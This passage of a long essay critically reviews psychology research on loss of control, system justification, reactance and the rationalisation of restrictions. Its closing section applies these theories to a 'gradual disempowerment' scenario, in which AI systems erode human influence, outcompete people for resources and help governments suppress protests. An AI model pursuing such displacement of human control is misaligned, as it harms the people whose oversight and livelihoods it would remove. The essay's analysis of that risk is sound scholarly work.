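A rough calculation shows how small an effect on belief the replication should have produced. The American tau of −.144 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about −.22. If we generously assume that this correlation arises entirely because low control leads people to believe in God, then lowering someone's sense of control by one standard deviation should raise their belief by 0.22 standard deviations. The task lowered sense of control by at most 0.08 standard deviations, so belief should have risen by only about 0.02, too little for any experiment of a realistic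 size to detect.

The effect of even a better task would be hard to detect. If the task lowered control by 0.6 standard deviations, as in the first conspiracy experiment, belief should rise by about 0.13 standard deviations, which would take some 900 people per group to detect. On these assumptions, the null result in the replication was almost inevitable, and the large effects in the early experiments are implausible.

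Compensatory control theorists could reject the assumptions by arguing that people react sharply to a sudden loss of control but have time to get used to a lack of control that lasts for years. That is possible, but the correlation among Americans would then reflect a different process, and the theorists could no longer cite it as support for the experiments.

Critics of the theory still have to explain some correlations. There is a small but real link between low control and belief in God among Americans. Hoogeveen and colleagues add that, in four of their seven experiments, van Elk and Lodder found similar links between a general sense of low control and a preference for patterns and order. Critics can answer that belief in a controlling God lowers people's sense of their own control, or that poverty and illness affect both. These explanations are reasonable, but nobody has shown that they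 account for the whole relationship.

At least one large experiment also found something close to the predicted effect. Storm, Rutjens and van Harreveld (2020), in *Personal experience or cultural tradition*, surveyed about 2,000 Christians in the Netherlands and Denmark. Participants read either that they could control their financial future or that they couldn't, and gave three reasons why this was so. Some then rated personal reasons for calling themselves Christian, such as "God watches over me", while others rated collective ones, such as a Christian upbringing.

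After a control threat, Christians in both Denmark and the Netherlands identified more strongly with the personal reasons. Storm and colleagues had expected Danish Christians, many of whom belong to the national church without believing in God, to stress tradition, and Dutch Christians to stress belief. They concluded that insecurity draws people to a higher power rather than to the traditions of a group.

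This result favours compensatory control theory in one respect, since group-based control theorists might expect a threatened believer to value membership. But celebrating Christmas or being baptised does not make Christians a group that gets things done, so the experiment is not quite a fair test of the group-based theory. It also had no neutral condition, so the difference may have arisen because Christians felt less need of God after writing about being in charge of their finances.

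Storm and colleagues' task differed from the failed one in several ways that may matter. It concerned money, which worries many people. It asked about the future instead of a pleasant memory, and it made people argue that they were helpless. The participants were also all Christians, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because religious Americans in the replication did not respond more strongly than others.

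Van Elk (2022), in *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs*, suggests why a short task might have so little effect on belief in God. He describes a cross-cultural study in which the best predictor of people's supernatural beliefs was how visibly their parents had practised their religion, for example by attending services. If people acquire their faith mainly in childhood, a short memory task is unlikely to change it. Van Elk still thinks religion can give people a sense of control, but only in countries where being religious is normal, which would fit the difference between Americans and the Dutch.

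The failures therefore count heavily against the claim that recalling a loss of control makes people more religious, superstitious or conspiratorial, but much less against the claim that losing a job or a home does so over months or years. Researchers could test the second claim by following the same people through a factory closure and comparing them with people in a similar town whose factory stayed open.

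### From God to government

Hoogeveen and colleagues did not ask their participants about government, so their replication does not refute the claim that a control threat increases support for governments. They speculate that Dutch people who lack control may rely on the state or on science instead of God, but their experiment cannot show whether they do.

Doubt about the effect of low control on belief in God also makes its effect on support for the state less certain. The government experiments came from the same research programme and drew on the same theory. If low control creates a general need for order, both effects should share a cause.

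A weak task might shift political attitudes without changing religious belief, because most people form their religious beliefs early and keep them, while their opinion of a government can change with a week's news. The 2008 researchers themselves called it striking that such a simple task could change beliefs about God. A Dutch atheist may also see the state, but not God, as a plausible source of order.

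Some of the evidence on government does not depend on the recall task, so a flaw in that task would not affect it. The 67-country survey measured how much control people felt they had in ordinary life, and the experiment with the green circle used a video about incompetent officials. But the insurance explanation could also account for the survey results, and a single experiment from the original team is weak support for a theory.

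There have been few independent checks. A replication atlas from FORRT, a network that promotes open research, lists only one replication of *God and the Government*, the failed one on belief in God. The atlas lists none of the studies on government.

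## Whether people with less power defend the system more

Recalling a moment of helplessness may be too mild an experience to change anyone's politics. But many people have little money, status or influence for most of their lives. If this leads them to defend the system, large surveys should show it.

### Two versions of the claim

According to the status-legitimacy hypothesis, disadvantaged people sometimes see the system as more legitimate than advantaged people do. System justification theorists assume that people want to think well of themselves, their group and their society. A company director can do all three if she believes that society is fair, because that means she earned her position. For a cleaner, the same belief conflicts with wanting to think well of herself and her group, because it might mean that she and people like her deserve their low pay. Psychologists call the discomfort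 of such a conflict cognitive dissonance. The cleaner could reduce it by insisting more strongly that society is fair.

The strong form of the hypothesis is that the cleaner will think society fairer than the director does. The weak form is only that she will think it fairer than her interests alone would lead her to think. If the director rates society's fairness at 7 out of 10 and the cleaner rates it at 5, the strong form is false for these two people. The weak form is still true if the cleaner's interests alone would have led her to answer 3.

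Researchers can test the strong form by asking people of high and low status the same questions. The weak form is harder to test because researchers can't observe how the cleaner would have answered from self-interest alone. They have to work out whether ordinary interests, hopes and loyalties can explain her answer.

Psychologists also disagree about which form the theory implies. Jost says critics have repeatedly credited him with the strong form, although he and his colleagues wrote in 2003 that disadvantaged people are not usually the system's keenest defenders. He expects their wish to think well of themselves and their group to weaken their support, and finds it remarkable that working-class people accept the status quo as much as they do. But the critics had some reason for their reading, because in an earlier version of the 2003 paper, Jost, Pelham and colleagues (2001) concluded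 that the people who suffer most from a state of affairs are the least likely to question or change it.

### Surveys of status and legitimacy

The conclusion that people with less power defend the system more came from American opinion surveys. Jost and colleagues found that African Americans and people on low incomes more often regarded economic inequality as justified and necessary for society. Jost reports that disadvantaged Americans also tended to trust the government more and to be more willing to restrict criticism of it.

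Brandt (2013), in *Do the disadvantaged legitimize the social system*, named the hypothesis and tested it on a much larger scale, combining two long-running American surveys with the World Values Survey for a total of 151,794 people. The average effect across years in the United States and across countries was usually close to zero or the opposite of what the strong form predicts. Brandt concluded that the predicted effect is not robust.

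Jost replies that Brandt extended the hypothesis to areas such as gender and education, which the original research had not covered. He adds that Brandt found little consistent evidence of group self-interest either. If rich and poor people trust institutions about equally, self-interest doesn't explain that trust well. This argument is fair if status and support are almost unrelated, but it works less well if higher status consistently goes with more support.

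*Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries* found this. Brandt led this later project, whose co-authors included both critics of system justification theory and Jojanneke van der Toorn, who helped develop it. The researchers collected 66 samples in 30 countries, with 12,788 participants. Participants placed themselves on a ten-rung ladder whose top stood for the people with the most money, the best education and the most respected jobs. They also answered four sets of questions about whether society is fair, whether they trust the government, how much confidence they have in institutions such as the courts and banks, and whether differences in status are legitimate.

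In every country, people who placed themselves on a higher rung saw the system as more legitimate, though the size of the association varied. The difference between the bottom and top rungs was about 15% of the full range of the legitimacy scales, which would be about 0.9 points on a scale from −3 to +3.

The researchers also looked for conditions that might reverse the association. Dissonance should be strongest where people feel free to choose, since a person who has no choice has less to justify. The hypothesis should therefore have the most support in countries with extensive civil liberties, but the positive association was stronger in those countries. The researchers tested eight such predictions, involving factors such as self-esteem, inequality and a meritocratic culture. The association sometimes disappeared, but it never became reliably negative.

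Most of the participants were university students, and few were probably as poor as the people the hypothesis is mainly about. However, about a third placed themselves below the midpoint of the ladder, and Brandt's earlier, nationally representative surveys did not support the strong form of the hypothesis either. A survey of homeless people might still give a different result.

Disadvantaged people can also support society's ideals without defending the system as it is. Zimmerman and Reyna found in *The Meaning and Role of Ideology in System Justification and Resistance* (2013) that people of all statuses endorsed the system's ideals more to promote a better society than to defend the actual one. Low-status people were more likely to notice gaps between the system's goals and its results, and were more dissatisfied with the American system. A poor person who agrees that hard work should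 be rewarded may therefore be criticising society for not rewarding it.

The result may also depend on how researchers measure status. In a New Zealand doctoral thesis, *Across borders and time*, Valdes (2025) compared people's own sense of their status with objective measures in China and the United States. In both countries, people who felt higher in status justified the system more. In China, the objective measures gave weak and inconsistent support to the status-legitimacy hypothesis. A further study of 42 countries mostly favoured explanations based on personal and group interest.

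Where people place themselves on the ladder depends partly on how they see their lives. Someone who is content may place herself higher and also judge society more kindly, even if her income is low. This could explain part of the positive association in the 30-country study. It would not be a reason to accept the strong form, because objective measures have not consistently supported it.

### Low status and low control

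Compensatory control theory concerns how much control people feel they have over their lives, so the tests of status do not test it directly. A small farmer with little money or prestige, for example, may still feel in control because he decides how to spend each day. The 30-country estimate also held participants' sense of power constant, so it describes the effect of status among people who felt equally powerful.

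Jost cites a Chinese study by Zhang and Zhong in which adults with less income and education tended to have more children and to have them earlier. This made them more dependent on government support, which the researchers thought made them more willing to defend the government's authority. If so, their dependence explains this willingness better than their low status does, and poor people who receive nothing from the state might not share it.

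Nguyen, McPhetres and Deci (2020), in *Beyond God and Government*, measured social class and personal control separately, along with trust in government and religious belief. They combined surveys of 490,579 people in 104 countries, carried out between 1981 and 2014. Participants rated how much "freedom of choice and control" they had over the way their lives turned out. The measure of trust combined confidence in the government and parliament with a rating of how well the political system worked. These are the correlations:

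| | Personal control | Trust in government | Religious belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social class | .138 | .026 | −.028 |
| Personal control | | .077 | .017 |

People in higher social classes felt more in control, but class and sense of control shared only about 2% of their variation, so a study of one is weak evidence about the other.

The correlation between control and trust in the government was slightly positive, so people who felt less control trusted the government a little less. If people who lack control generally compensated by trusting the government, the correlation would be negative. The correlation between control and religious belief was also positive, though almost zero. With so many participants, even correlations this small are statistically significant.

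People can want more from a government they distrust, so this finding doesn't necessarily contradict the 67-country survey of 2008, in which people who felt less control wanted the government to take more responsibility. Together, the two surveys suggest that people who feel less control demand more of the state but don't see it as more legitimate.

Nguyen and colleagues mainly studied what correlates with well-being. A difference of one standard deviation in personal control correlated with a difference of 0.29 standard deviations in life satisfaction, compared with 0.07 for trust in government and 0.06 for religious belief. They conclude that personal control benefits people whether or not they rely on God or the state.

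Compensatory control theorists could accept this, since they also think most people prefer to rely on themselves. Their theory implies that trust and faith should help most when people feel little control, and the main models did not test this. Religious belief seemed to weaken the effect of income inequality on health only in wealthy economies, and in poor economies more religious people reported worse health. This counts against a simple version of the idea that religion helps people through adversity.

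### Group interest or a separate motive

Even if the strong form of the claim fails, some disadvantaged people do support a system that seems to work against them. Jost cites tests of implicit bias, which measure how quickly people link groups with pleasant or unpleasant words. Often 40% or 50% of a disadvantaged group's members, and sometimes more, show a bias in favour of the more advantaged group. However, a person can pick up unflattering associations with her group from the surrounding culture without believing that the group deserves its position.

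Chuma Owuamalam, Mark Rubin and Russell Spears argue that no special motive to defend the system is needed to explain why disadvantaged people support it. Their model assumes that people want to see the world accurately and to belong to groups they can be proud of. *System Justification Among the Disadvantaged* (Caricati and Owuamalam, 2020) summarises three ways these motives could lead disadvantaged people to support the system.

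One explanation is that members of a low-status group may say that another group does better simply because it is true, much as a losing football team admits that it lost. Jost objects that poor people and sexual minorities do not feel that they have played a match and lost it. He adds that a team accepts defeat only if it thinks the rules and the referee were fair, and would otherwise complain of cheating. His objection is convincing where people say that inequality is fair, because a cleaner who says that directors deserve to be richer is doing more than accurately reporting that they are.

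Another possible explanation is that disadvantaged people support a system because they expect it to let their group rise eventually. Jost responds by citing a survey of low-income Americans that he, Langer and colleagues had analysed in *Ideology and the Limits of Self-Interest*. Only 24% believed that they might become rich one day, while 47% did not and 29% were unsure. Those who did scored no higher on system justification than the others.

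This answer only partly succeeds because the survey asked people about becoming rich themselves. A poor immigrant may have no hope of that but still expect her children, or immigrants in general, to do better. In the 30-country study, people who thought that they and others like them could move up in society saw the system as much more legitimate, and this was also true among people with low status.

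The same study found that people who expected status differences to last saw the system as less legitimate. This fits the hope explanation, since a fixed hierarchy offers no way up, but the two questions about stability were only weakly correlated. Owuamalam's team cites an experiment in which university rankings either stayed the same or went up and down from year to year. The psychologist Robbie Sutton, in comments that Jost reproduces, objects that random movement in a ranking is not the same as a prospect of progress.

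Jost also says that hope is compatible with his theory, because people may be motivated to exaggerate social mobility. That makes the two views hard to separate, but researchers could compare people's estimates of mobility with the true rates. If hope alone explains support, disadvantaged people who estimate mobility correctly should support the system only where mobility is high. If people are defending the system, those who depend on it most should overestimate mobility most.

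The remaining explanation is loyalty to a larger group. A member of a religious minority who thinks of herself mainly as a citizen may support the national system because she regards it as her own. Caricati and Owuamalam cite a study in which members of a religious minority who emphasised such a shared identity justified the system more. Jost replies that this doesn't explain why poor people would identify with a nation whose arrangements favour the rich. He cites evidence that poor people identify more strongly with their nation than rich people do, and that people with a strong national identity are less supportive of redistribution. Both camps can accept this evidence, but they disagree about whether national loyalty causes people to support the system or is one form of that support.

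Another explanation, from Caricati, is that disadvantaged groups may accept a hierarchy because most of them still rank above some other group. In one of his studies, nurses, who rank below doctors, were more likely to justify the hierarchy of health professions when they could compare themselves with healthcare assistants, who rank below nurses.

Jost's best argument against explanations based on people's interests is that defending the system can harm disadvantaged people. In a Chilean study that he cites, gay men who justified the system more had more negative feelings about homosexuality, which were associated with more anxiety and depression. Once the researchers adjusted for those feelings, system justification was associated with less anxiety and depression. Accepting the system may therefore both comfort and harm people. The harm makes it unlikely that their support is simply good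 for them, but it does not prove that they have a separate motive to defend the system, because people often pursue their interests in ways that hurt them.

### Cause and effect over time

The small correlation between personal control and trust in government may arise because control affects trust, but also because a government that takes bribes and ignores its citizens reduces both. The latter could hide a real tendency to compensate, since people who lost control might trust the government more than they otherwise would, but still less than people in well-governed countries do.

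Life satisfaction could also affect people's answers about both control and trust. In Nguyen and colleagues' data, it correlated at .396 with personal control and .118 with trust. Adjusting for it reduces the correlation between control and trust from .077 to about .03. But the adjustment may remove too much, because a sense of control might make people more satisfied, which might then make them more trusting. The surveys cover more than 30 years but mostly sample different people each time, so researchers cannot use them to settle this by following the same people over time.

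The COVID-19 pandemic suddenly took away much of people's control over their work, travel and social lives. It is hard to use as a natural experiment, though, because any rise in trust in government during a lockdown would have several possible explanations. It would fit compensatory control theory, but it would also fit the view that dependence creates legitimacy, because many people needed the state to pay their wages or provide a vaccine. Group-based control theorists could say that people were backing the representatives of a nation that was acting together. Some people may simply have thought their government was doing a good job.

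Researchers would need to have measured the same people's sense of control before and during the pandemic to separate these explanations. Compensatory control theory predicts that, among people who depended equally on the state, trust would rise most in those whose sense of control had fallen most. General approval of the government's response would raise people's trust whether or not their sense of control had fallen. A rise in prayer would be even harder to interpret, because bereaved and frightened people may pray for comfort without believing more strongly that God controls events.

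Valdes followed the same people through four waves of a New Zealand survey, but tracked status rather than personal control. In the first analysis, people who justified the system more were later more satisfied with their lives, and then felt higher in status. Feeling higher in status did not lead to more system justification in the same way. This suggests that status and legitimacy may be associated in one-off surveys partly because seeing the system as legitimate leads people to feel higher in status.

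However, the effect disappeared in a stricter analysis that separated lasting differences between people from changes within each person. Some people are consistently more satisfied, feel higher in status and think better of society than others. The effect in the first analysis may have reflected those stable differences rather than one change causing another.

Valdes also examined system justification around New Zealand's 2023 general election. An election gives one side's voters more political influence and the other side's less, without directly changing most people's control over their own lives. In general, people's support for the system followed their interests as electoral winners or losers, as Owuamalam and his colleagues would expect. Even so, some disadvantaged people on the losing side continued to justify the system. Their sense that the system was under threat explained this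 better than optimism about the future did, which favours Jost's account over the hope explanation. But people who already value a system may be quicker to see it as threatened, so their support may have caused the perceived threat rather than resulted from it.

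## When people accept a loss of control and when they resist it

Low status alone does not make people defend the system, and experiments on personal control have shifted political attitudes in both directions. Greenaway et al. (2015) list attachment to one's own group and reliance on secular and spiritual authorities as reactions to a loss of personal control. These findings need not conflict if people react differently under different conditions.

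Kay and Friesen (2011), in *On Social Stability and Social Change*, argue that people justify their social systems only some of the time, and are more likely to do so when the system is threatened, when they depend on it, when they cannot escape it, or when they have little personal control.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Why Do People Defend Unjust, Inept, and Corrupt Systems?* illustrates the effect of threat with the sharp rise in approval of President George W. Bush, Congress and the police after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But the attacks threatened Americans as well as their institutions, and people may have rallied to their nation, as group-based control theorists would expect. Experiments can threaten the system alone, and Wakslak and colleagues cite studies in Israel and the United States in which such threats led people to endorse stereotypes that credit rich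 and poor with different virtues, which makes inequality look more balanced.

The four conditions may not affect the same people. In an experiment by Banfield, Kay and colleagues (2011), a threat to the system made people favour domestic products over foreign ones only if they already had little faith in the system. In the 2008 experiment, by contrast, recalling a lack of control increased resistance to change only among people who trusted the government. Someone who distrusts her government might therefore defend it when a foreigner criticises it but not when she loses her job.

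### Being unable to leave

Inescapability is the belief that one cannot leave a system or reverse a rule. *Restricted Emigration, System Inescapability, and Defense of the Status Quo* (Laurin, Shepherd and Kay, 2010) reports three experiments on its effects. In one, 28 Canadian women read that moving abroad would become either easier or harder over the next few years (Association for Psychological Science, *People Who Cannot Escape a System Are Likely to Defend the Status Quo*). They then read that Canadian men's starting salaries were 20% higher than women's. Women who expected leaving to become harder were less likely to blame the system for this gap.

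One version of the study included 28 women and 26 men. Women who had read that Canada was hard to leave rated "genuine differences between men and women" at 5.23 out of 9 as an explanation, compared with 3.07 for women who had read that it was easy to leave. The first group also rated unfairness lower (5.15 against 6.43), but this difference was not statistically significant. The men believed the passage too, but their explanations did not change. This fits the idea that people explain away an injustice when they might suffer from it themselves.

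The researchers repeated the experiment with Germany in place of Canada to test whether people simply assume that a country which is hard to leave must be fair. The Association for Psychological Science's *No Exit* reports that the effect disappeared. In the third experiment, they found an effect similar to the one for Canada, using participants' own university and another measure of support.

Even the women who felt stuck thought unfairness explained the pay gap about as well as genuine differences did. They had become less decided, but they did not defend the gap. The experiment with 28 women also had no neutral group, so the prospect of being stuck may have had no effect, and the prospect of leaving easily may have made women more critical. The passage used in these experiments cited experts on population movements. It blamed nobody and did not say that the Canadian government was closing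 the border.

People have sometimes rebelled when their governments actually stopped them from leaving. *No Exit* gives the example of Soviet Jews who were refused exit visas and formed dissident groups that attacked the whole regime. *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates* finds that active opposition in East Germany improved a person's chances of getting permission to leave. This gave citizens a reason to join the opposition, although the state also punished dissidents for applying.

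These cases do not refute the experiments, because both states let some people out, and an applicant who knew that others had left could hope to follow them. Still, few real borders are completely closed, which limits how far the laboratory finding applies. Laurin suggests that poverty can trap people too, so the poor may be the most motivated to defend the system, but the surveys of status and legitimacy give this little support.

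### Certain and uncertain restrictions

*Reactance revisited* (Sprengholz, Betsch and Böhm, 2021), a study of vaccine mandates and shortages, describes reactance as involving anger and negative thoughts that motivate people to win back a restricted freedom. In a classic experiment by Jack Brehm and colleagues, people rated a record as much more desirable after learning that they could not choose it as a gift. Rationalisation is the opposite response, in which people see the good side of a restriction or decide that they never much wanted what they have lost.

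Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) proposed in *Reactance Versus Rationalization* that how people respond to a restriction depends on whether it is absolute, meaning complete, certain and permanent. A ban is nonabsolute if it exempts some people, might not pass or will expire.

In the first experiment, 76 undergraduates read that experts thought lower speed limits would make cities safer. A control group read nothing more. The other students also read either that the government would definitely lower the limits, or that it would do so if a majority of officials voted for the change, which they probably would. Compared with the control group, students told the change was definite viewed it more favourably (*p* = .04), while those told it was only probable viewed it less favourably (*p* = .06). Both effects came from students who drove often (*p* = .02 for each). Attitudes barely changed among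 students who rarely drove, whom the lower limits would affect little.

A law that is certain to pass might also look better because it seems to have met no opposition. To address this possibility, the second experiment had 258 Americans read about the dangers of using a phone while driving. Most also read about a planned ban that was certain, very likely or somewhat likely to pass. The setting was the United States for half of the participants and India for the other half. The information about opposition was the same in both settings, but only the American ban would affect the participants. They then rated how important using a phone while driving was to them and how much it would bother them if they couldn't.

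Americans who thought a ban was certain at home cared less about using their phones than those who read that a ban was certain in India. When the ban was only likely, those who expected it at home cared more. Whether the ban was very likely or somewhat likely made no reliable difference, so even a small chance of defeating it seemed enough to provoke reactance.

Some of these comparisons are weaker than the paper reports, because the researchers calculated the *p*-values for comparisons of two groups as if they were comparing four. When recalculated from the published test statistics, the *p*-value for the difference between the American control group and an American ban that was certain rises from .02 to about .06. For a very likely ban, it rises from .04 to about .10. The main result, that the effect of certainty depended on the country, is still highly significant (*p* < .001).

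*Turning Restriction Into Change* reports a later experiment that compared absolute and less absolute versions of a mandatory environmental initiative with a voluntary one. Reactance averaged 2.28 and 2.51 for the mandatory versions and 2.13 for the voluntary version, and neither mandatory version differed significantly from the voluntary one. If mandatory rules provoke little reactance, an experiment can't show that certainty removes it. The result therefore fails to confirm the 2012 pattern but isn't good evidence against it.

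People may also need to notice that they are losing a freedom, and be able to think about it, before they object. In Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013), *Response to restrictive policies*, participants reacted favourably to restrictive policies if nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or if something did but they had little mental capacity to spare.

Personality alone does not determine whether people resist or accept a loss of control. In *From fighting the system to embracing it*, Knight, Tobin and Hornsey found that losing control led people who are prone to reactance, and who tend to oppose authority, to justify the system more. The researchers argue that such people want control so much that they will sometimes overcome their dislike of authority to restore it. They may therefore fight a particular rule and still defend the wider system.

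### Before and after a rule takes effect

Participants in these experiments only imagined a new rule. Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, surveyed people around the dates when real changes took effect. She expected people to rationalise a change more once it was in effect.

The first change was San Francisco's 2014 ban on selling plastic water bottles. Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* reports that Laurin surveyed 29 residents the day before the ban and 50 others in the following week. The later group viewed the ban more favorably, but both groups were small, so their views may have differed from the start.

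Before Ontario banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios in 2015, Laurin asked smokers in the province where they smoked. She asked 127 of them again two days before the ban and 121 two days after it. Those asked after the ban said they had done less of their smoking in the prohibited places than they had first reported, while those asked before it did not change their estimates, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*. Laurin thinks the smokers adjusted their memories to make the law less upsetting. Two days of smoking elsewhere might also have influenced their estimates of what they usually did.

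The third study, which Laurin preregistered, followed 621 Americans through Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. They rated him in early December, in mid-January and in the three days after he took office. After the inauguration, nearly twice as many people became more positive about him as became more negative. The shift also occurred among people who had preferred another candidate and among those who disliked his performance at the ceremony. Participants' ratings of how real the presidency felt seemed to account for the shift.

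Since everyone lived through the same inauguration, Laurin had no comparison group. Days of ceremony and news coverage may have improved people's opinions in ways they did not recognise. The ratio also shows how many people changed their minds but not by how much, so it can include people who still dislike the president, but slightly less strongly than before.

This study also does not fit well with the idea of absoluteness. A presidential term lasts four years, so under the 2012 definition it is nonabsolute and should provoke reactance. The two bans were already certain before they took effect, so certainty alone cannot explain why opinions changed afterwards. Laurin's explanation, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, is that as a situation comes to feel real, people feel less able to change it and more able to adjust their own response. If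 she is right, people's reactions depend on whether they think they can change the situation now.

The size of the shift varies too. Support for abortion rights in the United States increased in the year after the Supreme Court recognised them in *Roe v. Wade*, but attitudes to same-sex marriage changed less after the court legalised it.

### When people blame the outside power

In most studies where people came to accept a restriction, it had a benign purpose. Lower speed limits and phone bans save lives, and smoking bans protect bystanders. In the recall task, participants choose which event to recall, so the experimenters don't control whether anyone was to blame for it. We can learn little from these studies about how people respond when the authority that took away their control also offers them order.

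Suppose a ministry closes the waters where a fisherman makes his living. Compensatory control theorists would expect him to look for order elsewhere, because the ministry no longer seems to act on his behalf. He still needs a licence from the ministry to fish, so system justification theorists would expect him to feel some pressure to see the closure as fair. Group-based control theorists would expect him to join other fishermen if they had a chance of reopening the waters. Reactance theorists would expect him to value those waters more than before.

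A direct test would randomly vary what caused people to lose control (the government, a foreign company or a storm) and measure their support for the government. The main experiments in this debate did not do this. In the first Spanish election studies, participants who read that the economic crisis was uncontrollable may have blamed the governing party, but the researchers did not vary blame separately from loss of control.

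*Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions* comes fairly close to testing when people accept a loss of control, because it varied whether a restriction was justified. Reactance averaged 3.84 among people facing an illegitimate restriction, 3.78 among those facing a legitimate one and 2.19 in a control group. A good reason apparently did not make people mind less. But with 57 people in three groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the two kinds of restriction. People can also accept that a rule is legitimate and still resent it.

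The evidence on benevolence comes mainly from the flood experiment in five European countries. A government that helped people gained legitimacy, and dependence on the government reduced its legitimacy only among those it had not helped. These results are consistent with the view that people want an outside power to be on their side, but less consistent with the view that dependent people will excuse a government that neglects them.

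In the 2008 experiment with the green circle, people who saw officials fail felt more in control themselves. In Kay and colleagues' 2010 experiments, an unstable government led people to believe more strongly in a controlling God. Neither study suggests that people cling to a government because it is failing. The Association for Psychological Science notes that after Hurricane Katrina, many Americans blamed the victims rather than the federal agency that failed to rescue them. But those Americans may not have depended on the agency themselves, so the example is weak evidence that people excuse an incompetent power they rely on.

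During the pandemic, governments were partly responsible for the loss of control, because rules on shops and workplaces made it harder for some people to pay for rent and food. *We're all in this together* reports that financial hardship was linked to more reactance against public health rules, so people who had lost control of their finances were more inclined to resist the state. It also reports that focusing on the community weakened this link, so a strong sense of "we" can also lead people to go along with an authority.

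### Approval, resignation, silence and compliance

Some drivers who quietly obey a lower speed limit approve of it. Others are resigned to it, thinking it wrong but not worth fighting, and still others obey only for fear of a fine and hope the next government will repeal the law. All of them appear to accept the limit.

Researchers sometimes describe different things as acceptance. In the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the 2011 review, Kay says system justification "isn't the same as acquiescence", because people who justify the status quo come to see it as what should be. In the association's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With*, which covers the 2012 results, Laurin describes a person who faces an unavoidable restriction as thinking "I'm better off if I just give up", which sounds more like resignation.

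The measures do not always separate approving of a restriction from minding it less. In the speed limit experiment, Laurin and colleagues averaged how much students supported lower limits with how little the limits would annoy them. Support and annoyance shared only about a quarter of their variation (*r* = −.49), so a higher average could mean more approval or just less annoyance. In the phone experiment, participants rated the freedom they stood to lose, not the law itself. A person can decide that phoning from the car doesn't matter much and still think the government should not ban it. The Ontario smokers played down how much the ban affected them, but that does not show they approved of it.

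The Canadian women's explanations of the pay gap come closer to approval because they concern whether society is fair. The San Franciscans' answers do too, because people surveyed after the bottle ban also thought it infringed less on their rights. Attitudes to Trump also improved on average, but huge crowds marched against him the day after his inauguration, so a small rise in approval can coexist with much open resistance.

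Anger may help to distinguish people who approve of a system from those who are resigned to it. In an experiment with May Day protesters in Greece, reminding them of a stereotype that justifies the system made them less angry on behalf of their group and less willing to protest. Resigned people would also be unwilling to protest, but they could be as angry as before. If so, they would probably act as soon as protest seemed likely to work, whereas people who had come to approve of the system would need to change their minds first.

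Laurin and colleagues suggested in 2012 that the Arab uprisings fitted their theory. Citizens would rationalise a regime that seemed permanent, then turn against it after seeing similar regimes fall. But many may never have approved of their rulers. They may have kept quiet because they feared the police or thought they were alone in opposing the regime, then seen from the protests abroad that a revolt could succeed. Either account would explain a long silence followed by sudden anger. To distinguish them, researchers would need to know what people privately thought before the uprisings, which people living under a dictatorship have good reason to hide.

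The table shows what each theory predicts when people lose personal control. Some predictions are inferences, because the theorists have not addressed every condition. "Support" means approval, not just compliance.

| Condition | Compensatory control theory | System justification theory | Group-based control theory | How well tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People cannot leave the system or reverse the rule | Support if the system provides order | Support | Little collective action, and perhaps a turn to outside order | Partly: small experiments and three field studies by Laurin and her co-authors, with measures that often mix approval and resignation |
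| People may be able to leave or reverse the rule | Support if the system provides order | Weaker support | Action for change if the group can achieve it | Partly: two experiments found reactance in individuals but did not measure group action |
| People blame the outside power for their loss | A search for order elsewhere | Support may survive if people depend on the power | Action against the power | Poorly: the main experiments did not vary blame |
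| People do not blame the outside power | Support if they trust it | Support if they depend on it or cannot leave | Support if it represents a group that can act | Indirectly: many experiments involve no obvious culprit, but their results conflict |
| The power seems benevolent | Support | Support, especially among dependent people | Support if it represents their group | Partly: in the flood experiment, help raised legitimacy but dependence did not |
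| The power seems hostile | Belief in its influence without support for it | Some support if people depend on it, up to a limit | Resistance | Poorly: mostly historical cases and studies of conspiracy beliefs |
| The power seems incompetent | Reliance on God, another institution or oneself | Some support if people depend on it | Attempts to replace it | Partly: experiments from one research programme support the first prediction |
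| People's own group can act | No specific prediction | No specific prediction | Stronger attachment to the group and support for its goals, especially change | Partly: small experiments in Spain, France and Germany gave mixed results |
| People's own group cannot act | Support for a trusted outside power | Support if people depend on the system or cannot leave | A turn to outside order | Poorly: support for the governing party rose in one Spanish experiment during a political deadlock, but both control theories can explain this |

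## What the theories predict about systems run by AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without any AI system seizing power. People now influence these systems on purpose, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also because the systems need them. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive, and it needs soldiers and police officers, who could refuse its orders. If AI did most of the work and policed the streets, the government would need its citizens less. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil revenue, which have less reason to listen to taxpayers.

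In the milder of two predicted outcomes, people stay wealthy but have less and less say in what happens. In the worse one, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials.

### Whether people would resist

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would not necessarily notice this process and coordinate to stop it. Economic growth might hide the loss of influence. Companies that profit from AI could use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion. A government with advanced AI might also predict protests and shut them down before they had any effect.

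People might overlook the change or fail to stop it for these reasons even if nobody approved of it. They would resist even less if those who lost control came to see AI-run systems as legitimate, and more if the loss made them angry.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks such scenarios treat the public as onlookers. He objects that they include feedback that speeds up the loss of influence but none that slows it down. He expects AI to divide people into opposing camps. "AI-loyalists" would include people whose jobs depend on AI companies or who have grown attached to AI companions. "Anti-AI radicals" would include people who have lost work or autonomy.

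Jedlička doesn't estimate how many people would join each camp. His critique also doesn't refute all of the original argument, because people could resist and still lose. The theories of lost control help here by specifying conditions under which people would join one camp or the other.

### The argument for endorsement

Compensatory control theory and system justification theory together suggest an argument that people would endorse AI-run systems:

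1. People feel that they are losing control over their lives.
2. AI-run systems look orderly, competent and on their side.
3. People depend on these systems and cannot leave them.
4. They therefore come to see the systems as legitimate.

The first premise doesn't follow from AI making more of the decisions. The second combines several qualities that an AI-run system could have separately. A system that always gives the same answer to the same facts looks orderly, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make laws too complex for people to follow without its help. If Friesen was right that unstructured hierarchies lose their appeal for people who lack control, rules that nobody understands should lose their appeal too.

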